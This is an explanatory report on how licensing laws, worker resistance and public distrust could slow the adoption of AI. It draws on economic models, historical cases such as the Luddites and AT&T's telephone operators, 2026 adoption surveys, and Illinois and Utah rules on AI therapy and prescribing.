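# How regulation, worker opposition and public distrust could delay the economic effects of AI

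## From what AI can do to what the economy uses

AI systems can already do much of a bookkeeper's work. A bookkeeper sorts a firm's payments and receipts into accounts such as rent, wages and travel, checks the entries against the bank statement, and closes the books each month. Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read an invoice, propose an account for it and flag entries that do not match. A study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, included in the International Center for Law & Economics' research review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, found that accountants with AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and moved about 9% of their hours from data entry to work such as talking with clients. Firms still pay people to keep their books, and many of them still sort payments and receipts by hand.

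The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming able to do a task and its being widely used for that task. It matters for estimating when AI will affect the economy, because output, wages and employment respond to the AI that firms use and hardly at all to the AI that they could use but don't. A technical forecast, which estimates when AI will be able to do something, gives only the start of the lag. The lag matters even more for AI workers, which are AI systems that do a whole job, or most of its tasks, in place of a person.

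Part of any adoption lag comes from the technology's shortcomings and the work of reorganising a firm around it. Law, opposition from workers who now hold the affected jobs, and distrust among customers and voters can cause further delay, referred to here as social friction.

### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an accounting program that reads invoices. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of its use through an economy. Social friction can enter at more than one stage. A regulator that withholds approval keeps a product off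 the market, while a union contract may stop one employer from using a product that is still on sale.

Diffusion has two dimensions, the number of users and how much each of them uses the technology, and the first can be high while the second is low. By one estimate discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This difference also makes comparisons with older technologies less reliable. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the personal computer reached 20% within three. But computers were expensive, and a household that bought one may have used it for hours a day, whereas the count of generative AI users includes people who tried a free chatbot twice.

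The share of firms or people using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly at first, because few have the technology and few others have seen it work. It then rises quickly as users multiply, prices fall and suppliers learn what customers want. Later it flattens, because the remaining non-users would gain least from the technology or find it hardest to adopt. The symmetrical version is the logistic curve, where the pace of new adoption depends on the number of current adopters multiplied by the number of eventual adopters who remain. Growth is therefore fastest when half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The curve levels off at a ceiling, which may be far below 100%. Social friction may delay the start of the rapid rise, make it less steep, or lower the ceiling for as long as a rule or an attitude lasts.

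*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long countries took to adopt new technologies, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over roughly two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but under ten years for the internet, and newer technologies generally arrived faster.

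The 45-year average is a poor guide to AI in a rich country. It includes many poor countries, where technologies tended to arrive late. It also covers only the time from invention to a country's first real use of a technology, not the time the technology then takes to spread along the S-curve. And it combines every cause of delay, so we can't tell from it how many of the 45 years came from hostile guilds or cautious legislatures and how many from high prices or a shortage of engineers.

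Electric power shows that the lag can be long even when social friction contributes little to it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which draws on the economic historian Paul David, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified saw little gain in efficiency until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Firms could learn how to do this only by trying it, industry by industry. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can stall or dip before it rises because firms pay for redesign and training first.

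### Reasons why work stays with people

Several things might explain why a person still does the bookkeeper's job. The table sorts them into five kinds and marks which are social frictions.

| Why a person still does the work | What it looks like in bookkeeping | Social friction? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot do the task well enough | It loses the thread of accounts that run over many months | No |
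| Users cannot easily check the work, or cannot rule out a rare disaster | The owner cannot tell a correct tax entry from a plausible wrong one | Sometimes: when distrust outlasts the errors that justified it, or when unclear liability makes firms hold back |
| People value having a human do it | A client wants to talk to somebody who knows the family business | In part: this is a taste, though surveys rarely separate it from distrust |
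| Nobody has got round to the change | The old software does not connect to the new, and no one has a free week to fix it | Mostly no, but quiet foot-dragging by staff can look the same |
| Somebody deliberately keeps the work for people | The law requires a licensed accountant's signature | Yes |

Cost is a separate obstacle to adoption. An AI system may do good work and still not be worth buying once a firm counts the set-up, the staff training and the hours people spend checking its output.

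The last row covers reserved tasks, which law, contract or custom requires a person to do even when AI could do them. These are the clearest social frictions. The row on checking is much harder to classify. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Doctors who ignored the tool were responding sensibly to a bad product, so the resulting delay was due to the technology. The delay would be social if doctors kept ignoring a later tool that had worked well for a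 long time.

The categories also reinforce each other. When outsiders find work hard to check, incumbent workers have a respectable argument for a law reserving it to them, and the law may stay in force after the checking problem has gone. A lasting preference for human service is different because it lowers the level that adoption eventually reaches. It may never fade, in which case it would be a mistake to treat it as a delay.

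### Adoption in late 2026

The United States has the most frequent official figures, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the two weeks to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of firms with employees reported using AI in some part of the business, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to the copy of the series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts recent use at about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 24% among those with fewer than 50.

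Changes in the survey's wording complicate longer comparisons. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that this phrase left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under this narrow question. The subsequent jump to 17% or 18% came from the new question. The wording changed again in October 2026. Under an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The first two results under that name, 24.2% and 25.0%, are close to the earlier trend.

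Firms that use AI mostly make limited use of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special supplement to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks they still did themselves. AI-related job cuts occurred in 2% of firms.

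The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees were using at least one AI technology in June 2026, nearly three times the 12% in late 2023. Over the same period, the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. Only 10% of adopters described their use as extensive, though this figure is tentative because the question is new and large firms often could not answer it.

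Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the survey of businesses run by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. By 2025, about 20% of firms used text mining, and about the same share used software that generates language. Roughly 15% used three or more kinds of AI, up from 3% in 2021. These figures are averages over countries and industries that count a small industry as much as a large one, so they will differ somewhat from the share of all European firms. The share using at least three kinds was above 20% in Sweden and Denmark but below 10% in Italy and Greece.

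Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. An executive asked whether the company uses any AI will think of more uses than an office manager asked about the past fortnight, and surveys that lean towards larger firms also produce higher figures. Yet the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI differ by a factor of two or three, but estimates of how heavily they use it are fairly similar. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) summarises economists as telling Kevin Warsh, the chair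 of the Federal Reserve, in November 2026 that AI use was "wide but shallow".

### Low use and resistance

Most of the gap may have causes other than resistance. In the United Kingdom, 58% of information and communication businesses use AI, compared with 13% of construction businesses. The fact that most AI products work with text and images can explain that difference without any opposition from unions or regulators. When the ONS asked businesses with ten or more employees what had prevented or delayed adoption, 41% named no barrier. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers named by the rest, and between 7% and 14% of businesses, depending on their size, cited cost. Businesses cited employee concerns and regulation less often.

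The European answers suggest the same, though less clearly. Cette and colleagues report that close to a fifth of firms cited some mismatch between AI and the business (poor data, incompatible equipment, missing expertise, or no use for it). Close to a tenth cited legal uncertainty, privacy or ethics, and 4% cited cost. Smaller firms seem more worried about the law. In an OECD survey summarised by the International Center for Law & Economics, 54% of small and medium-sized firms without generative AI gave legal or privacy concerns as a reason for not using it, almost as many as the 57% who thought it unsuitable for them. The Center, a think tank sceptical of regulation, uses this to argue for clearer rules, but the answers are equally consistent with owners never having looked into what the law requires.

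Managers' answers can also understate social friction. Firms tend to discover obstacles only when they encounter them, and all the obstacles in the European data became more common as AI spread. Most firms today are buying AI tools for their staff. Few have tried to replace a worker with AI, which is the step most likely to provoke opposition from unions, licensing boards or customers. Low reported resistance in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if many firms tried to replace workers at once.

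A better test compares similar industries under different rules. Cette and colleagues ran a test close to this across 15 EU countries, controlling for whatever was common to each country, industry and year. AI adoption was lower in industries with high staff turnover, which rules on hiring and firing affect most, when those industries were in countries with strict rules. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this association. Still, it suggests that law may slow adoption even when managers don't mention it, since an employer who holds back because redundancies are slow and expensive may well report the obstacle as cost in a survey.

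## Why people who lose from a technology can block it, and how long past resistance lasted

Rules that make replacing workers slow and expensive usually exist because somebody campaigned for them. Economists attribute the success of such campaigns mainly to how a technology's gains and losses are distributed among people.

Suppose an AI worker could take over a job that 10,000 people now do. Each of them would lose $40,000 through lower pay and time out of work, or $400 million in total. The service would become cheaper, saving 100 million buyers $10 each, or $1 billion in total. The country would be $600 million better off. But a worker who stands to lose $40,000 has good reason to put $1,000 into a campaign and to vote on this issue alone. A buyer has only $10 at stake, less than the value of the hour it would take to write to a legislator. If every worker gives $1,000, the campaign against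 the AI worker has $10 million. If one buyer in a thousand gives $5, the campaign in favour has $500,000.

Workers are also tempted to let others pay for the campaign to protect their jobs, since a law that saves those jobs also benefits workers who contributed nothing. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in the 1960s. A union or professional association that already collects dues can overcome it, but the buyers of a service rarely have a similar organization.

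The example leaves out the company that sells the AI worker. If it expected to keep $200 million of the gains, it would have more reason to lobby than any single worker. Concentrated losses therefore help explain why workers organise, but are a weaker explanation of why they win. The calculation also changes if AI becomes able to do many jobs at once. If 30 million jobs were under threat, the people who stood to lose them would matter as voters, although bookkeepers and lorry drivers have no common organisation. Many buyers would be among them, and saving $10 on each of fifty services would not make up for a lost salary.

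### Voters, work rules and political power

Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996), in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, modelled the conflict as a series of votes. An earlier draft, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), explains the reasoning more simply. In its model, people live for three periods and their skills are specific to one technology. Someone who works with a technology for two periods can become a manager in the third, and managers earn more when many young people work under them. A new technology draws those young people away, so managers and middle-aged people on the way to becoming managers vote to forbid it. The young have no skills to protect and vote to allow it. Older unskilled workers also tend to favour the new technology, because young people who leave to learn it stop competing with them for work.

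Because the three generations are equal in size, if all the young vote for the new technology, its opponents need the votes of more than three quarters of the other two generations to block it. In the draft's examples, the initial mix of skills determines whether the economy keeps growing or stops adopting new technologies altogether. The 1996 version produces a long cycle in which incumbents prohibit new technology until enough of them have left the economy. Innovation then resumes, and the new innovators become the next incumbents.

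In this model, the losers need enough votes to block a technology, and how concentrated their losses are makes no difference. The model does not easily explain one of the draft's own examples, the typesetters who delayed computerised typesetting in many rich countries even though they were never close to a majority of voters. It also rules out payments from winners to losers, and the draft acknowledges that allowing them might fundamentally change the model's predictions.

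Under this model, opposition to AI would come from mid-career workers who have spent years acquiring skills that AI workers would make less valuable. Students should be more favourable, unless AI workers take the entry-level jobs first. The cycle suggests that professionals who have built a business on using today's AI tools may also oppose later systems that need no professional, because they would lose that business.

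*Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1999) attributes the power to block a technology to groups within each industry. In its model, a coalition of workers or other suppliers is the only seller of its services to all firms that use a particular production method. Herrendorf (2004) defines such monopoly rights as the exclusive right of insiders to supply labour in a sector, together with their coalition's right to block efficient technologies and working practices. Guilds, professional associations and trade unions are examples of such coalitions. A coalition does not need the support of most voters as long as it controls who may do the work.

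Prescott and Parente calculated that ending the monopoly could raise output roughly threefold with the same inputs. According to the 1997 version of their paper, earlier studies had put the losses from monopoly at a few percent of output at most. Their figure is so much larger because the coalitions in the model keep whole industries on inferior methods and make them use those methods badly. The calculation was meant to explain why poor countries are poor, and nobody observed a country's output triple after it abolished such monopolies. It is little help in estimating how much a rich country would lose by restricting AI.

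Foreign competition weakens the groups that block new technology. Parente, quoted in *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are*, considers trade a very good way to get rid of vested interests because it exposes local monopolies to better methods. If he is right, licensed professions and strongly unionised workplaces would probably resist AI longest, especially where customers cannot buy from abroad. Hospital nurses are better protected from foreign competition than translators, whose clients can send documents abroad.

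Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, objected to both accounts. A group strong enough to forbid a technology should also be strong enough to tax it, so it would seem to have no reason to give up a share of the larger output. They argued that the group may block the technology because adopting it could make the group lose its political power, and with it the ability to collect the tax.

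In their model, a monopolist who controls the government decides whether to keep out a rival with better technology. The monopolist blocks the rival if

(q − s)T + P − sR > C

where T is the money that whoever holds power can take from citizens, P is the monopolist's profit from the old technology, R is the most it could collect by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking. The chance of staying in power is q if the monopolist blocks and s if it does not.

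Suppose T is 100, P is 20, R is 30 and q is 0.9. If the new technology doesn't threaten the monopolist's power, s is also 0.9 and the left side is 0 + 20 − 27 = −7, so blocking loses money even if it costs nothing. If the same technology, with the same lost profit, would cut the monopolist's chance of staying in power (s) to 0.5, the left side is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45, and blocking pays at any cost below 45.

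Acemoglu and Robinson use railways to illustrate how rulers who fear losing power can block a technology. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners stood to lose from industrialisation in all of these countries, but those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not resist. Rulers in Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that railways and factories would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and differences in wealth could account for some of the gap. Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), adds that rulers are unlikely to block development when they face strong political competition or are very secure. They are most likely to block it when competition is limited but their power is under threat.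 Foreign danger can lead them to stop blocking it, as it did in Russia after defeat in the Crimean War.

The same reasoning applies to a union. In the example of the 10,000 workers, a charge of $4 on each buyer would cover all the workers' losses and still leave each buyer $6 better off. But once AI workers had replaced the union's members, the members could no longer strike, and a later government might stop the payments. Workers who foresee this have a reason to refuse an offer that looks generous.

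| Account | Who blocks | Source of their power | Likely opponents of AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and Ríos-Rull | People with skills tied to the old technology | Enough votes | Mid-career workers, if AI threatens many occupations |
| Prescott and Parente | Groups with exclusive rights over a kind of work | Control over who does the work and how | Licensed professions and strong unions |
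| Acemoglu and Robinson | Groups that would lose political power | Influence that they still have but expect to lose | Insecure governments, and unions or professions whose influence depends on their numbers |

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Early nineteenth-century England provides unusually detailed evidence on whether labour-saving machines cause unrest. Farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks with a hand-held flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, named after a mythical leader. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including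 arson, looting and machine-breaking.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared the spread of threshing machines with the locations of England's Swing riots of 1830–32 across 9,674 parishes. They identified the machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine, compared with 13.6% of parishes without one.

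That comparison alone cannot show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Wheat was the only grain that the early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with lighter soil had more machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were. These parishes also had more riots in 1830–32, though they had not had more before.

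The soil-based estimate is that one additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the direct comparison gives fewer than 0.4. The larger number is hard to take literally because the average parish had 0.3 riots. Many machines never appeared in the sources. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one, so each recorded machine probably represents several others. The evidence that machines contributed to the unrest is much stronger than the evidence on how many riots each one caused.

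Access to other work affected how strongly machines were linked to riots. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where enclosure had taken away common land on which labourers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, but they are relevant to AI because a displaced bookkeeper is less likely to resist if there is other office work nearby. AI workers that took over several kinds of office work at once would remove that alternative.

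The study measures how machines affected riots, but the effect of riots on machines is harder to establish. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, before the army restored order and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Even where no machines were broken, fear of trouble may have kept some farmers from buying them. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to employ that he set them to work with spades instead of using a plough.

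### The Luddites and the ban on exporting machinery

The Luddites had begun breaking machines two decades earlier, in February 1811, when workers in the lace and hosiery trades of the English Midlands started attacking stocking frames, which knitted hosiery. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, puts the losses in this first wave at about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, or 4%. Wool workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire joined in during 1812, and smaller waves continued until early 1817.

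The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in February 1812, and the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites over the next two years. Parliament also repealed legal protections that workers had relied on, ending the remaining protective laws for the woollen trade in 1809 and the old apprenticeship laws in 1814. The Luddites had a great deal to lose but little power over Parliament, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect resistance to fail under those conditions.

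Machine-breaking had been more effective in the eighteenth century. Horn reports that protest and intimidation often, perhaps in most cases, led officials to make employers give way to custom. He also argues that machine-breaking had a greater effect in France than in England. French workers attacked machines in 1789, at the start of the Revolution, and fear of another uprising discouraged French entrepreneurs from mechanising for years afterwards. English entrepreneurs could count on the army. War and political upheaval would have discouraged investment in France anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the delay machine-breaking caused.

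Britain's ban on exporting machinery protected a different group of potential losers, manufacturers who feared foreign competitors equipped with British machines. John Holker, for example, who was born near Manchester, spent decades collecting English industrial secrets and recruiting English workmen for the French government, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Parliament responded with a series of laws against exporting important tools and machines, and restricted skilled workers from going abroad.

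Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found that Britain's controls on machinery exports became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce between 1780 and 1843. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's work. The ban also divided British industry. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that it sacrificed machine makers to the interests of other manufacturers.

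The controls lasted for decades, but they may have delayed foreign industry for less time than that. They are also a poor guide to how a ban on using AI workers would fare. A smuggler had to get a machine past customs only once, whereas a hospital using a forbidden AI system would have to hide it from inspectors, staff and patients every day.

### Telephone operators at AT&T

Resistance can appear to explain a long delay in adoption that has other causes. Almon Strowger invented the automatic telephone switch, which connected calls without an operator, in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company replaced its last manual exchange in 1978.

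Operators had good reason to object. They made up more than half of AT&T's workforce in the 1920s, and the number employed in a town's telephone industry fell by nearly 50% when the town changed over. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that former operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. The losses were therefore concentrated among existing operators, as the theory of organised resistance requires. Newspapers reported the job cuts, and operators' union representatives confronted AT&T executives at hearings in Congress.

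Yet Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute most of AT&T's delay in replacing operators to the company's organisation and costs. Tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment was neither cheaper nor better than operators. Even when the equipment improved, AT&T could not simply replace operators with it, because they also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. The company needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings, and it had to teach customers to dial. It put letters on the dial so that callers in large cities, who had been asking for exchanges by name, could dial the first letters of the name.

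Town size mostly explains the remaining decades of delay. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers, so manual switching became very difficult in large cities. It worked well enough in small towns, where an expensive machine saved little. By 1940, automatic switching had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study but only 7% of those ranked below 500th. The share of young women with jobs is a rough measure of how hard operators were to hire, and towns where it was higher did not change over any sooner.

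Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to complete the same change, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. State-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries. Similar delays under different owners and regulators make a purely American explanation, such as the stance of one union or regulator, less likely. Social friction may still have played some part, since AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices and some customers resented having to dial. The American delay came mainly from billing, directories and small towns, but someone who knew only the dates and the hearings in Congress could easily have blamed the operators.

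### Stopped, delayed or moved

All of these technologies, including power looms, threshing machines and railways, eventually spread despite resistance. But resistance may have delayed a technology in a particular place by a generation or more. People in the English town of Trowbridge were still rioting against the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, between 1810 and 1813, nearly 80 years after John Kay patented it. Russia began to change its policy on industry only after the Crimean War ended in 1856, when Britain had been running steam railways for about 30 years. It is not known how much of each delay resistance caused.

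Resistance also affected where technologies developed. If Horn is right about France, fear of machine-breakers there gave English manufacturers a longer lead. AI could shift between countries more easily than looms did, since a firm can buy software services from abroad. Work that must be done on site, such as nursing or electrical repairs, would be much harder to move.

These cases may make resistance look weaker than it was. Historians write mostly about technologies that eventually succeeded, and a machine that a guild suppressed as a prototype may have left no record. Famous episodes of resistance also tend to be violent, and people often turned to violence after petitions and negotiations had failed. Peaceful resistance that succeeded, such as weavers winning a concession from a local magistrate, is less well known.

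A fairer test would list technologies when they became usable, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow each one through several countries. The railway comparison does this for only one technology, which was chosen because the differences between countries were large.

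## Laws that reserve work for people

The coalitions in Prescott and Parente's model keep a technology out by controlling who may do the work. A common legal form of that control is the occupational licence, a permission to do certain work for pay that usually requires training and examinations. The share of American workers who need a licence rose from 5% in 1960 to 25% in 2020, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that campaigns for deregulation.

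A licence adds to the adoption lag only when it covers tasks that AI could otherwise do, so licensing laws don't necessarily close a quarter of American work to AI. Nurses need a licence, but a hospital may still use software to write up their notes. Barbers' licences delay AI very little because software cannot cut hair.

### How a law can keep a task human

A state typically defines an activity, such as prescribing drugs or giving legal advice, and makes it an offence to offer it without the right licence, which only a person can hold. A company that sold an AI doctor's services would therefore break the law even if its patients recovered faster than anyone else's.

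Rules that require a human signature or review are looser, because AI may do nearly all of the work as long as a licensed person approves the result before it takes effect. Minimum staffing rules require a minimum number of workers however much AI can do. California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care, so a unit with 20 patients needs ten nurses on duty. If AI took over half of their tasks, care might improve and shifts might become easier, but the hospital would still need all ten. Laws that require a human driver in a vehicle work in the same way. A legislature can also explicitly ban AI from a role, which stops even licensed professionals from handing the work to it.

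A law that requires a person to review each case limits output to the reviewer's speed. If checking a case takes six minutes, one reviewer can clear at most 80 in an eight-hour day. An AI system might prepare 10,000 cases overnight, but a firm would need 125 reviewers to release them the next day. The gain can still be large, because a professional who used to spend 30 minutes on each case finished 16 a day and can now finish five times as many. After that, preparing cases faster or more cheaply does not raise output per reviewer, which grows only if checking gets quicker or the law changes to let reviewers check fewer cases.

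The cap depends on reviewers actually checking each case. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each one can sign 960 in an eight-hour day, and customers then pay for a signature that gives them little protection.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also schedule appointments, process insurance claims and keep therapy notes, but clients must first consent in writing if the therapist records or transcribes the session. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

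Under Illinois law, therapists can use AI to save time on paperwork, but an hour of therapy still takes an hour of a therapist's time. Even a perfect AI therapist could add only as many sessions as fit into the time saved on paperwork.

The Illinois law probably has less effect outside professional therapy. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. People in the state can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their troubles, and whether its replies count as therapy may depend largely on how the company presents the product. The ban may therefore keep AI out of paid therapy without preventing people from having many of the same conversations with chatbots.

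### AI prescriptions in Utah

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Together with the agency that regulates a profession, the office can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. Its first clinical trial involves Doctronic, whose chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. According to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

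The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review for Doctronic's prescription renewals, and Doctronic can earn lighter review. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

The Utah pilot has moved slowly. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it did not recommend renewal, the doctors considered it too cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the results provide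 little evidence about rare dangers. The state has made the second phase harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed to fill 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of medications before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Even in the third phase, the company would depend on doctors. Once the law relaxes, the main limit would be how often the AI refers requests to them. Suppose doctors spend six minutes on each case and check 10% of the AI's renewals. If the AI renewed every prescription, one doctor could support 800 requests a day. But if it kept referring 28% of requests, every 100 requests would need about 35 reviews (28 referrals and seven spot checks), and one doctor could support only about 227 requests a day.

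In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write initial prescriptions (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health's system prescribes creams and gels for mild acne in adults, at prices from $4.99 a month. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription, which halves the number of cases per doctor. Doctors can switch to weekly reviews after the fact only if the system matches their decisions in at least 95% of cases and never misses a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing.

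A threshold like that can hold back an AI system that is as good as a doctor. In the Doctronic trial, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, according to *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the State of Utah to its medical board. If two doctors disagree about nearly one renewal in ten, no system could match both of them 95% of the time. Doctors may disagree less about acne, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

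### The two states in late 2026

By October 2026, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI had permission to renew prescriptions in Utah, while Nolla and Expect Fitness, which offers physical therapy exercises, could assess and treat new patients. Two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined the state's experiment with AI physicians, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state office running the experiment had asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

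All of these permissions are temporary. Doctronic's first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and state law allows at most two one-year extensions, with a separate decision by the office on each. The Illinois Act has no expiry date. If neither legislature acts again, Illinois will keep its ban and Utah's companies will eventually lose their exemptions. Utah, the more permissive state, has therefore postponed deciding whether to let AI do this work permanently.

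Utah has not given AI a licence. Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor, and patients can still sue for malpractice. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that the state has in effect licensed something that is not human. The Utah office rejects that description, but a licence for AI is among the long-term options it has put to the medical board. Federal regulators would first evaluate the system's training, and the system would then serve a "digital residency" under state supervision.

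Other states are divided too, so a company may be able to sell an AI service legally in one state but break the law by selling it in another. Nevada has also restricted AI therapy (Rinehart 2025, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). Perrone reported in July 2026 that Texas and Wyoming were waiving rules for AI companies, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs where a state authorises it and federal regulators have cleared the system.

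### A debt case from summons to hearing

Whether a legal task needs a professional often depends on who does it and for whom. Suppose a debt collector sues someone for $3,000. The defendant must find out what the summons means, decide how to respond, file a written answer and perhaps attend a hearing. Details vary between American states, but these are the usual rules.

| Step | Does the law require a lawyer? |
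|---|---|
| Explaining the summons and the deadline | No, anyone may give general information |
| Advising this defendant on the best defence | Yes, if another person or a company gives the advice |
| Filling in the answer form | No, if the defendant decides what to put; usually yes, if someone else chooses the defences |
| Signing the answer | No, for people who represent themselves; yes, for most companies |
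| Delivering the answer to the court | No |
| Speaking at the hearing | No, for people who represent themselves; yes, for most companies and for anyone speaking on another person's behalf |

A defendant without a lawyer can ask a chatbot for help with everything up to the hearing. The legal risk falls on the company that provides the chatbot, because the rules against unauthorised practice apply to whoever offers advice. The line between general information and advice is often unclear. Explaining that old debts can become unenforceable is information, but telling a defendant that their own debt is too old to enforce is probably advice. A useful chatbot will do both in the same paragraph.

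If the collector sued a small company instead, its owner could use the same chatbot to prepare the same answer but would usually need a lawyer to sign it. Even if AI cut the lawyer's work from three hours to 20 minutes, the company would still have to find and pay a lawyer.

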